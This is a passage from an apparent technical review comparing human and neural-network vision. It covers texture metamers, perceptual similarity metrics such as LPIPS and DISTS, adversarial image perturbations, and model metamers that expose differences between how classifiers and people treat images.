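An observer who sees the difference once in ten trials should therefore score 40%. Guessing over 100 trials usually gives a score between 24% and 43%, so 40% could easily be luck, and a chance-level score from such a small experiment is weak evidence that two images look the same. Over 1,000 trials, guessing usually gives between 30% and 36%, so a score of 40% is unlikely to be luck.

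In an odd-one-out test, the images of the same kind can be identical copies or different samples, and this choice changes what the test measures. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, showed three greyscale images in succession, two of them identical, so observers could use any visible difference, even one misplaced twig. Balas (2012), in *Contrast Negation and Texture Synthesis Differentially Disrupt Natural Texture Appearance*, showed four different patches at once. Three were different parts of one natural texture and the fourth was synthetic, or the other way round. Observers had to judge the texture as a whole because matching individual spots didn't help. An image of a leopard's coat with its rosettes rearranged would fail Wallis and colleagues' test on close inspection, but it might pass Balas's.

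Eye position matters because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to look around. Some of their synthetic pictures were hard to tell from the original photograph when observers looked at the centre, but obviously different when they looked towards the edge. Balas instead let people look around freely for as long as they wanted, and they took about 2.5 seconds per trial.

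CNNs and ViTs usually process every part of an image at the same resolution, so a classifier can use differences that a person would miss in a brief glance. Showing images briefly is useful for comparing a classifier with a person's first impression. But testers should let people inspect both images for as long as they like before claiming that a change is invisible.

### When matched statistics fool people

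Freeman and Simoncelli's 2011 experiment is the best-known attempt to make whole scenes that look alike. They divided a photograph into overlapping regions that grew larger with distance from the point of gaze, measured the texture statistics in each region, and synthesised new images with the same statistics. The size of the regions was set by a scale factor, which is each region's width divided by its distance from the point of gaze. At a scale of 0.5, a region 10 degrees of visual angle from the point of gaze is 5 degrees wide.

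Observers could not tell two such images apart at scales up to about 0.5. In V2, the brain's second visual area, the part of the scene that each neuron responds to grows at about the same rate. Many researchers therefore took the result as a sign that people see the outer parts of a scene as texture.

But Freeman and Simoncelli's observers compared synthetic images only with each other. Wallis and colleagues note that two samples of white noise are also hard to tell apart, although neither could pass for a photograph. Wallis and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight observers and also had them compare the synthetic images with the original photographs. Ten of the photographs consisted mainly of texture, such as grass or gravel, and ten showed scenes with buildings, people or text. The table gives the estimated scale at which people began to see a difference.

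| Comparison | Texture-like photographs | Scene-like photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two synthetic images | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Original and synthetic image | 0.36 | 0.22 |

At a scale of 0.5, every observer could tell the originals from the synthetic images. The figure of 0.22 is an extrapolation, because people could still see the difference in the scene-like photographs at 0.25, the smallest scale at which the program could make images. Using features from VGG-19 instead of the original statistics did not solve the problem.

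The synthesis also matched the statistics of the scene-like photographs less closely, which could have made the differences easier to see. Wallis and colleagues checked this by leaving out the four worst matches, all of them scenes. The estimates were then 0.24 for scenes and 0.36 for textures, so poor matching doesn't explain the gap.

In a second experiment, they replaced one circular patch of a photograph, about six degrees from the point of gaze, with a synthetic texture. Observers hardly noticed even a patch with a radius of nearly five degrees if it replaced something like foliage. They readily noticed the three largest of the four patch sizes when the patch replaced part of an object or a border between surfaces. There were only four observers, two of them authors, but the effect was large. A tester who wants an inconspicuous variant of a leopard photograph would do better to resynthesise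 the grass than the leopard's face.

Broderick and colleagues found that the starting image also matters. They matched simpler statistics, including the energy of an image's patterns at several sizes and orientations. People could tell an original from a synthetic image at scales above about 0.065. Two synthetic images that started from different samples of white noise looked the same up to a scale of about 0.25. When the synthesis started from other photographs, that limit fell to about 0.11, because traces of the starting photographs remained, such as the lines between tiles. The 0.11 figure comes from a single observer, who was an author, but the explanation is plausible. Starting from noise reaches only a small and rather uniform part of the set of images that share the same statistics. Even if a few randomly started variants look alike, a variant found by deliberate search may still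 look different.

For pure textures, people can fail to tell an image from a synthetic version with matched statistics, even under close inspection. In 2017, Wallis, Funke and colleagues tested 12 natural textures in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features closely matches texture appearance for humans*. The table shows how many of these textures people could not tell from their synthetic versions.

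| Synthesis method | Brief view, away from the point of gaze | Free inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portilla and Simoncelli | 11 | 4 |
| Gatys and colleagues | 10 | 9 |

The two methods do about equally well when people see the patches briefly, but Gatys's is clearly better when people can look directly at them. *Beyond Bouma's window* applied Gatys's method to displays with two slightly misaligned lines, and the misalignment was hard to see in the synthetic versions. People can judge such small offsets very accurately, so a method that works for gravel may lose the detail that matters in another image.

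In *Textures vs Non-Textures*, Kurosawa, Orima and colleagues (2021) had eight people classify 500 photographs as texture or non-texture. The same people judged whether a version of each photograph with the same Portilla–Simoncelli statistics looked similar to the original. The two sets of judgments correlated at 0.92, so the photographs these statistics can reproduce are largely the ones people call textures.

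"Similar" is a weaker standard than "indistinguishable", so the correlation doesn't show that people would fail an odd-one-out test on the same images. But it does suggest a way to select reference photographs. A program that used only six summary statistics per photograph agreed with the majority of people on whether the photograph was a texture in 91% of cases. A tester could use such a program to find photographs whose matched variants are likely to look similar to people, then check the selection with observers.

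Familiarity also affects what people notice. When the textures were fruit and vegetables, the 13 people in Balas's experiment found a real patch among synthetic ones more easily than a synthetic patch among real ones. With abstract paintings, they found the synthetic patch more easily. Reversing light and dark in all four patches made the task harder for fruit and vegetables but had much less effect on the paintings. People apparently use the normal shading of familiar surfaces to find the odd patch, and the synthesis doesn't fully preserve that shading. A test that always hides a synthetic patch among real ones could overestimate or underestimate how well the synthesis works, depending on the material.

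### Objects with their features scrambled

Models can also be less sensitive than people to differences between images. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) compared real objects with synthetic images that contain similar visual features in scrambled arrangements. People easily notice such scrambling in objects and scenes, but not in textures. CNNs trained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to it, since their features hardly distinguished the real objects from the scrambled ones.

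Activity in the parts of human visual cortex that respond selectively to object categories didn't distinguish the real objects from the scrambled ones either. Since people can see the difference, either later processing picks up the arrangement or brain scans are too coarse to show where the brain represents it. Recordings from monkeys give some support to the first explanation. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes how the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, responded to objects that varied independently in shape and texture. Both properties could be decoded from the responses, but texture more accurately, and the responses grouped images by texture rather than shape about as strongly as neural networks did. However, varying shape and texture is a different test from scrambling an object's features.

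Jagadeesh (2022) suggests in his dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, that attention and the task determine which features the brain selects and combines. If so, a network's inner layers could resemble a stage of human vision while its final answers differ from people's. A tester interested in errors should therefore compare the network's final answers with people's answers.

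### Comparing people with networks on matched textures

In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (July 2026), de Paolis and colleagues tested people and networks on textures of varying realism. They made three synthetic versions of each photograph in the Describable Textures Dataset: a Victor–Conte binary pattern, a Portilla–Simoncelli texture and a Gatys texture.

Fifty-one people recruited online did an odd-one-out task. Each trial showed three textures from the same category, such as "braided", for 200 milliseconds. Two were of one type, such as photographs, and the third was of another, such as Gatys textures. People easily told the binary patterns from the rest but often confused the photographs with the two more realistic kinds of synthetic texture.

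Accuracy also depended on which type of image was the odd one out. One photograph or realistic texture between two binary patterns was almost always easy to spot, but one binary pattern between two more varied textures was harder. The odd-one-out score therefore reflects both how much the two matching images vary and how different the third one looks.

The networks were one CNN (VGG-19) and three ViTs: CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2, and iGPT, which learned to predict an image's pixels one after another. De Paolis and colleagues used Information Imbalance, which Glielmo and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead of giving the networks the odd-one-out task. The measure tests whether images that are neighbours in one set of features are also neighbours in another.

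Let A and B be the two sets of features and N the number of images. For each image, find its nearest neighbour in A, then look up how that neighbour ranks among all the image's neighbours in B. The measure is

Information Imbalance = (2/N) × (average rank in B)

The imbalance is almost 0 when every nearest neighbour is the same in both sets (an average rank of 1) and about 1 when the sets are unrelated (an average rank of about N/2). De Paolis and colleagues averaged the measure over both directions. They treat a value of 0.5 as a sign that two sets predict each other, but this is a loose relationship. With the dataset's 5,640 images, it means that the nearest neighbour in one set ranks about 1,410th in the other, on average.

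To compare two kinds of texture within a network, A can be the network's features for the photographs and B its features for the Gatys versions. In CLIP, the photographs, Gatys textures and Portilla–Simoncelli textures had an imbalance of at most 0.1 between any two sets. The imbalance between these sets and the binary patterns was about 0.65. The other two ViTs showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, the imbalance was about 0.9 for every pair of sets.

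Across the six possible pairs of the four kinds of texture, the imbalance correlated with people's accuracy at 0.96 for both CLIP and DINOv2, 0.94 for iGPT and 0.66 for VGG-19. Only the VGG-19 correlation was not statistically significant. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that ViTs represent textures more like people do, and suggest that the architecture may be the main reason.

Six pairs are too few to show that the CNN is worse. The approximate 95% interval for VGG-19's correlation runs from −0.33 to 0.96, which includes all three ViTs' values. Half of the pairs involve the binary patterns, which differ greatly from everything else, so a network could get a high correlation just by separating them from the rest, even if it captured none of the finer differences that people see.

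The measure also doesn't test whether a network can tell two kinds of texture apart. If a network gave every Gatys texture the same features as its photograph, plus one large constant, it could separate the two kinds perfectly. But the distances among the textures would match those among the photographs, so the imbalance would be almost 0. Another result in the paper suggests something like this happens. When de Paolis and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to name texture categories from the networks' features for photographs, the classifiers failed on the synthetic versions, even for the ViTs. Images that people often confuse in a brief glance can therefore be quite different inputs to a classifier.

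The treatment of positions may have put VGG-19 at a disadvantage. De Paolis and colleagues averaged the ViTs' features over all patches, which removes most of the layout, but they describe no such averaging for VGG-19. If its features kept their positions, a photograph and its synthetic version would look unrelated simply because their patterns lie in different places. This would explain why VGG-19's features showed almost no relationship between the photographs and the Gatys textures, even though the same type of network generated those textures by matching statistics at some of the same layers.

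Training is another possible explanation. The paper treats ImageNet as the common training set, but CLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger collections of images. A fair test of architecture would compare several CNNs with ViTs trained on the same images and average all features in the same way. It would also have the networks do the odd-one-out task, for example by choosing the image whose features lie furthest from the other two.

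### Does a brain-like network group textures as people do?

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis and colleagues, first released in April 2026) examines whether networks that resemble the visual system in general also represent textures as people do. Brain-Score is a collection of tests that measure how well a network predicts neural activity in primate visual areas and human behaviour in object recognition. The paper compares the Brain-Scores of 12 CNNs with how well their Gram matrices recovered people's texture categories.

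The correlations with seven parts of Brain-Score were all slightly negative, from −0.26 to −0.03, and none was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.41). Grouping generally improved in deeper layers.

With only 12 networks, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The 95% interval for the correlation with the average Brain-Score is about −0.65 to 0.48. Ten of the networks also belong to three families, so the sample has fewer than 12 independent cases. The finding is a good reason not to choose a texture model by its Brain-Score, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

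### Changes too small to see

Imperceptible pixel changes are the clearest cases of excessive sensitivity, because people can't find the difference even with unlimited time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2014 how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier's score for "leopard" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.004, about one step of the usual 256 brightness levels, changes the score by 0.00004. Changing every value by 0.004, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 6.

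If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total is about 6. In the softmax formula, lowering one class score by 6 divides its odds against another class by about 400, which can reverse the label. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 0.016.

Many real networks behave roughly like weighted sums when the input changes very slightly. A tester can confirm that people don't see such a change by showing them three images, two of them identical, and asking which is the odd one out. This test may be unnecessary when the change is only one brightness level, the smallest step the file format can store, because most people can't see that difference in a detailed photograph. For larger changes, testers often rely on a similarity metric.

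### LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim

Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). LPIPS passes both images through a trained CNN such as AlexNet or VGG-16 and compares the filter responses position by position. With F̂ᵢₖ for the response of filter i at position k, after scaling all the responses at that position to a standard length, the distance for a layer with M positions is

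d = (1/M) Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢ² (F̂ᵢₖ − F̂′ᵢₖ)²

The prime marks the second image, and the total distance is the sum over several layers. The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ to people's choices. Each person saw a small reference patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the one that looked closer to the reference.

Because LPIPS compares positions, it treats a rearranged texture as a different image. DISTS, short for Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity, tolerates rearrangement better. Ding, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (2020). For each filter, it computes two similarities:

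texture similarity = (2mm′ + c) / (m² + m′² + c)

structure similarity = (2s + c) / (v + v′ + c)

Here m and m′ are the filter's mean responses to the two images, v and v′ are the variances of those responses, s is their covariance, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. DISTS takes a weighted average of these similarities over all the filters and subtracts it from 1. Ding and colleagues chose the weights so that the resulting distance would agree with people's ratings of image quality and be small between patches of the same texture.

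A filter might respond to a reference image with (1, 0, 2, 1) and to a rearranged version with (2, 1, 1, 0). Both means are 1, so the texture similarity is 1. The covariance is 0, so the structure similarity is nearly 0. This filter would contribute a distance of about 0.5 if texture and structure had equal weights, and 0 if texture had all the weight. The LPIPS formula, without its scaling step and weights, would give a distance of 1, because the response has changed by 1 at every position.

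DreamSim compares whole images. In *DreamSim: Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues generated about 20,000 sets of three related images that differed in properties such as pose, layout and colour, and asked people which of two images was more like the third. They then adjusted several large image encoders so that distances between their combined outputs would agree with people's choices. DreamSim is therefore suited to judging whether two photographs show similar animals in similar poses, but it may be largely insensitive to exact pixel values.

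Whether two images count as similar depends on the metric. A low DISTS distance is useful evidence that a texturised leopard has the right coat, but a low LPIPS distance is more relevant when the variant should look like the same photograph.

### Why a small distance doesn't limit the change in output

A metric and a classifier can give different weights to the same change in an image. Imagine an image with only two properties: u, the strength of a broad outline, and v, the strength of a faint, fine pattern. People notice changes to the outline much more than changes to the pattern, so a good metric might be

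D = √((10Δu)² + (Δv)²)

where Δu and Δv are the changes in u and v. Suppose the classifier's score is

S = u + 10v

and the label is "leopard" if S is positive and "jaguar" if it is negative. The reference has u = 1 and v = 0, so its score is 1.

| Change to the reference | Metric distance D | New score S | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline weakened by 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | Leopard |
| Fine pattern lowered by 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | Jaguar |

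The second change is 25 times smaller according to the metric, but only that change reverses the label. The metric may accurately measure what people see, but it gives little weight to the property the classifier depends on most.

In a linear example, we can calculate the greatest possible effect of a given distance. If the classifier's weights are w₁ and w₂ and the metric's are m₁ and m₂, then

|ΔS| ≤ D × √((w₁/m₁)² + (w₂/m₂)²)

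The square root here is about 10, so a distance of 0.2 can change the score by about 2, as it does in the table. If the metric gave the fine pattern a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, the same distance could change the score by about 200. If the metric ignored the pattern, the change would have no limit. We can therefore infer a limit on the classifier's response from a small distance only if we know how the classifier's weights compare with the metric's in every direction, which we usually don't know for deep networks.

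LPIPS squares the differences between image features, which can make a small change seem less likely to affect a classifier than it is. For very small changes, halving the change to the pixels divides the LPIPS distance by about four but only halves the effect on a class score. If the distance falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, a tester might expect the effect on the score to become negligible, but it would still be about a tenth of what it was.

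Using the same network for the metric and the classifier would bring their weights closer together, but it would also make the classifier look more stable than it is. An LPIPS distance based on VGG-16 partly measures how similarly VGG-16 responds to two images. If the classifier under test is also VGG-16, selecting variants with a low distance favours those that the classifier is likely to treat like the original. A metric based on an unrelated network avoids this bias.

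### Attacks on metrics and more robust ones

Similarity metrics built from neural networks can themselves be too sensitive to small changes. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Ghildyal and Liu took a reference image and two distorted versions of it. They made small changes to the version that a metric rated as closer to the reference until the metric rated the other version as closer. All the metrics they tested were vulnerable to imperceptible changes, and some changes designed to mislead LPIPS also misled other metrics.

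Both good and bad scores can be wrong. If an image has been optimised to lower its LPIPS distance, that distance may no longer reflect what people see. The same problem can arise, less obviously, when a tester generates thousands of variants and keeps those with the lowest distances, because this favours images whose differences LPIPS underestimates.

Researchers have since built more robust similarity metrics. *LipSim: A Provably Robust Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, so it is possible to prove that no total pixel change within a certain size could reverse a particular similarity judgment. The guarantee doesn't cover larger pixel changes that people would overlook, such as those caused by shifting the whole image slightly.

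In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues instead used adversarial training to keep the output of CLIP's image encoder steady under small pixel changes. They then measured the similarity of two images by the distance between their outputs. Without further training on similarity judgments, this metric agreed with people better than existing metrics did in the same setting. With further training on those judgments, it matched the best metrics on ordinary images and was much more robust. Resistance to invisible changes and agreement with people can improve together, at least for this encoder.

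Even a robust similarity metric doesn't limit how a classifier responds to a change in an image, which requires a guarantee about the classifier itself. The metric should give a very small distance for a change people can't see, even if that change reverses the classifier's label. The better a metric predicts how similar images look to people, the less we should expect it to reveal that a classifier depends on something people can't see.

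### What a tester may infer from a high similarity score

If a metric has predicted human judgments well on one kind of change, a high similarity score (or a small distance) is reasonable evidence that people would find two images that differ in that way similar. A metric that matches human judgments on blurred and compressed patches may not match them on synthetic leopard coats. The score is also weaker evidence if the tester used the metric to make or select the images. A second metric built from a different network is then a useful check, but the two may share some mistakes.

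The distance at which a difference becomes visible varies between images, even for the same kind of change. When Wallis and colleagues replaced patches of images, the changes were hard to see in foliage and easy to see on objects. A tester can set a threshold for a particular set of images by giving people an odd-one-out task on a sample, letting them inspect the images freely, and finding the distance below which they do no better than chance. The sample should include images that changed the classifier's label, because visible faults are likely to be more common among them.

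Even if a score perfectly predicts how similar two images look to people, a high score doesn't show that the images should have the same label. Close-ups of a leopard's coat and a jaguar's could get a high score, but a classifier that gives them different labels may well be right.

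## When a model treats images alike but people do not

An image classifier has to discard information. An ImageNet classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels to 1,000 scores, so many different images must produce the same scores. Much of this invariance is useful, because a leopard is still a leopard in dim light or from another angle. It is excessive if the classifier also discards differences that change what people would call the image. To find such cases, researchers construct an image that a model treats the same way as a given photograph, and then check what people see in it.

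### Where a network loses information

If every score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, at least 149,528 independent changes to the image would leave all 1,000 scores exactly the same. For a deep network, roughly the same count applies to very small changes. But the early layers don't have to lose anything, because they often hold more numbers than the image does. These are the sizes for ResNet-50:

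| Stage | Numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Image | 150,528 |
| First filters | 802,816 |
| End of first block | 802,816 |
| End of second block | 401,408 |
| End of third block | 200,704 |
| End of fourth block | 100,352 |
| After averaging over positions | 2,048 |
| Class scores | 1,000 |

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that two common operations discard information even where there is room to keep it. One is the ReLU, which replaces negative responses with zero, so that (3, −1) and (3, −5) both become (3, 0). The other is subsampling, which shrinks a layer by skipping positions. Keeping every second value turns both a striped pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) and a uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1). Engineers call this aliasing. Averaging neighbouring values before skipping would give (0.5, 0.5) for the stripes and (1, 1) for the uniform pattern, so the network could tell them apart.

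Because later layers can't recover what an earlier one has lost, the set of images that match a reference can only grow with depth.

### Making a model metamer

A model metamer is an image made to produce nearly the same activations as a reference at a chosen layer of a model. The name comes from the metamers of human vision. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

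1. Pass a photograph through the network and record every activation at the chosen layer, at every position.
2. Fill a new image with faint noise around mid-grey.
3. Pass the new image through the network and measure how far its activations are from the recorded ones.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, and return to step 3, for 24,000 rounds in total.
5. Keep the result only if the activations match well and the network gives it the same label as the photograph.

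With A for the photograph's activations and A′ for the new image's, the difference is

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. For step 5, the researchers compared the match with the matches between a million randomly chosen pairs of training images, on three measures, and required the metamer to do better than all of this could explain by chance. Very few images passed that check and then failed the check on the label.

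The procedure resembles Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, except that a metamer has to match the responses at each position and not just their averages. In the earlier example, rearranging two filters' responses left the Gram matrix unchanged but changed all eight responses by 1. For a metamer, that is a difference of √8/√12, or about 0.82, which is still far from a match. Because the synthesis itself does not discard layout, if a metamer has lost the leopard's layout, the layer's activations must not have determined it.

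### What people see in the metamers

Feather and colleagues took 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of the 16 everyday categories, and made metamers of each at several depths. People saw one version of each photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Each experiment ran online with about 20 people. In an earlier laboratory version, people had named 89% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

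The test is whether people can still name the object in the metamer, even if they can tell the metamer from the original photograph. Requiring the two to look identical would be too strict, because a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve details such as the exact shade of the sky. But if the network discards only what people discard when they name objects, all its metamers should still look like objects of the original category.

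The first experiment used five networks trained on ImageNet, among them AlexNet and ResNet-50. Metamers from early layers looked much like the photographs. People recognised fewer of the metamers from deeper layers and were close to guessing on those from the last layers, although each network still classified its own metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. Three of the five networks had placed first, second and fourth on Brain-Score, a set of tests comparing networks with primate vision. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

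The researchers then tried most of the usual remedies.

| Change to the network | Effect on how well people recognise its metamers |
| --- | --- |
| More training data | Recognition still fell with depth |
| Training without labels | Some gains in middle layers, close to guessing at the end |
| Training on Stylized-ImageNet | No detectable effect |
| Training with random pixel changes | No gain like that from adversarial training |
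| Adversarial training | Clear gains, but late layers still well below photographs |
| Smoothing before subsampling | Large gains in middle layers, little at the end |

Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet greatly strengthened its shape bias, but its metamers stayed as unrecognisable as before. This suggests that texture bias alone does not explain the problem.

Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made metamers more recognisable, but greater robustness did not seem to help further. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers was 0.31, which was not significant. With so few networks, the 95% interval is about −0.10 to 0.63, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Two versions of AlexNet that were equally robust to adversarial examples provide a cleaner comparison. One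 smoothed its responses before subsampling, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and added noise during training. People recognised far more metamers from the smoothed version.

We should be careful about calling the noise-like metamers errors. For the late layers, Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers, so these images belong in the "garbage class" of Tramèr and colleagues, whose definition doesn't count them as failures. The metamers show that an image can produce the network's activations for a leopard without looking like one, but they don't show the network mistaking an elephant for a leopard.

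### Invariances that belong to one model

Feather and colleagues tested whether metamers are unrecognisable to people because of something all networks learn from ImageNet. If so, other networks should recognise them. But other networks mostly mislabelled late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. They did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks and on middle-layer metamers from the AlexNet with smoothing. So each network seems to have its own invariances, some of which adversarial training and smoothing remove.

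Across 219 combinations of network and layer, other networks' accuracy on a set of metamers closely followed people's. This makes other networks an easy way to screen metamers before an experiment. Some of the agreement probably just reflects layer depth, since nearly everyone recognises early-layer metamers and nearly no one recognises late ones. The result doesn't show that people and networks would agree about which of two metamers from the same layer is easier to name.

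People may have private invariances too. A patch of noise might look like a leopard to one person and to nobody else, and networks would then be like people in this respect. Nobody can check this directly, because synthesizing such an image requires access to every activation, which we don't have for a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that ordinary changes to training and architecture already reduce the effect in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need large private invariances. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether people have any.

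### One picture with another picture's scores

Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier found a way to construct such images without a search. They built an invertible network, which can be run backwards to recover an image exactly from its output. The network turns an image's 150,528 numbers into 150,528 others. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the remaining 149,528.

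A tester can combine the 1,000 scores from a photograph of a leopard with the 149,528 ignored numbers from a photograph of an elephant, then run the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image has exactly the leopard's scores, but in the researchers' examples, such images looked like the picture that supplied the ignored numbers, which here would be the elephant.

The network was a reasonable classifier, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. The researchers also altered images until an ordinary ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same scores as a different picture, and got the same outcome.

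These images are closer to a real mistake than noise is, because people see a definite object of another category. Feather and colleagues describe the human tests of such images as informal, but the elephant is easy to recognize. However, the recombined image shows excessive sensitivity when compared with the elephant photograph instead of the leopard, so it is not clearly a separate discovery from adversarial examples. The ResNet-152 version is an adversarial example with the unusually demanding target of matching all 1,000 scores instead of one label.

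Why would training leave so much visible content out of the scores? Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, called cross-entropy. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of leopards and elephants, and either the skin or the outline is enough to tell them apart. The label then contains one bit of information. Write y for the label, x for the image, s for the scores, n for the ignored numbers, and I for the information that one thing gives about another. Then

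I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

where the last term is what the ignored numbers add once the scores are known. If the scores depend on skin alone, this reads 1 = 1 + 0. The network already has the whole bit, so learning the outline as well would not lower the loss. The outline stays in n, where it also gives a full bit about the label, and the classifier never uses it. On ordinary photographs no harm comes of this. It matters once somebody makes an image in which skin and outline disagree.

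A toy experiment showed the same thing. The task was to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The invertible network reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers found directions in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first did not use, did not have this fault, so those numbers contained the information needed to tell the spheres apart.

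As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from n, and train the network to make that classifier fail. If the network succeeds, all the information about the label has to be in the scores. They proved that this protects the network under certain assumptions about the altered images, one of which is that n doesn't become more informative about the label than it was in training.

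### Robustness to small changes can make invariance worse

A classifier can be too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others, and reducing one weakness doesn't necessarily reduce the other. In the earlier two-property example, the score was S = u + 10v, where u measured an outline that people notice easily and v measured a faint pattern. A tiny change in v could reverse the label. But weakening the outline by 5 and strengthening the pattern by 0.5 leaves the score unchanged, even though the picture looks very different.

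Training a network to resist small changes can even make it ignore more of the differences that people notice. In a 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues studied networks trained this way on MNIST digits. An easy way for a classifier to become robust is to round every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before classifying. If an attacker may add up to 0.3 to a black background pixel, it still rounds to 0, so the attack has no effect. But someone could use those grey levels to draw a faint extra stroke that a person would see, and rounding would remove it before the image was classified.

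The researchers tested trained networks by altering digits so that people would read them differently. For an 8, the program looked for the most similar digit of another class, such as a 3, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then grouped the pixels that differed between the two into clusters and changed some of those clusters in the 8 to match the other digit. This version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second version could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3.

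| Attack | Alterations that changed people's answer | Robust networks' agreement with people's new answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | Under 58% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | Under 5% |

Forty people judged the images. The second column of results covers only the alterations that worked, so the 5% figure is based on few images. Even so, networks that keep classifying a digit as an 8 after people have started reading it as a 3 are too invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness were more vulnerable to these alterations than ordinary networks.

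I think this result can be reconciled with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, because the sizes of the allowed changes differ so much. On MNIST, a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white, sometimes enough to turn one digit into another. One of the robust ResNet-50s in the metamer study was trained on changes with a total size of 3. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is 3/√150,528, or about 0.008 each, roughly two of the 256 brightness levels. A change that small hardly ever turns a leopard into something else. The trade-off should appear only when the bound is large enough to allow changes of category, although neither study tested metamers and bounded alterations on the same networks.

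Robust networks may also discard some of the same information as human peripheral vision. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) reports an experiment in which people compared images synthesised from the features of a robust network, from those of an ordinary network, and with a texture model of peripheral vision. When the images appeared further from the point of gaze, people's ability to tell them apart fell to near chance for the robust network and the texture model, but hardly changed for the ordinary network. This makes adversarial training look more human-like, though people can look again at whatever they missed, unlike a classifier that has discarded the detail.

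### Matching several models at once

If the problem is that each network has its own invariances, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier for people to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated such images in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusted each image over 40,000 steps to match the networks' activations, switching to the next network every ten steps. It matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

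Late-layer metamers from a group of four CNNs (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) were recognisable, as were those from a group of adversarially trained CNNs. Metamers from a group of four ordinary ViTs were still poor. Those from four adversarially trained ViTs looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them.

A metamer counts as "recognisable" here if other networks gave it the same label as its reference. Lukas and colleagues report no experiment with people, and rely on the earlier finding that recognition by other networks correlates with recognition by people. Averaged over about 25 networks, recognition was 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers. In their earlier attempts, recognition for late layers had usually stayed below 20%. The improvement looks real, but 48% is oddly low for early layers, whose metamers should be almost copies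 of the photograph. People recognised most early-layer metamers easily in Feather and colleagues' experiments. Noise left over from the synthesis may be causing the other networks to mislabel these images, and the same noise could explain some of the late-layer failures.

The improvement could also come simply from adding constraints. Matching four networks imposes far more constraints than matching one, and enough constraints of any kind will force the image towards the photograph. A control would match the same number of activations within a single network, for example by adding a second layer. If that worked equally well, the number of constraints would matter more than the variety of networks.

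### Searching for the edge of an invariance

A metamer matches the reference as closely as possible at one layer. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead looked for images that differ as much as possible from the reference while keeping one unit's activation, such as the score for "cup", near its reference value. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, maximizes the difference at some earlier stage.

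An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, the program tries 50 lists, ranks the pictures on both goals, and uses the best 30% to choose the next 50 lists, for up to 500 rounds. The search needs only the network's responses, not gradients (calculations of how each pixel affects the network), so it could in principle also run on neurons in a living brain.

For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the search reached an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, which is more than the distance between typical pairs of ImageNet photographs. When the researchers pushed on the pixels, the images changed mostly in brightness and contrast. Pushing on a middle layer changed texture and colour, and pushing on a late layer changed the viewpoint or added more objects.

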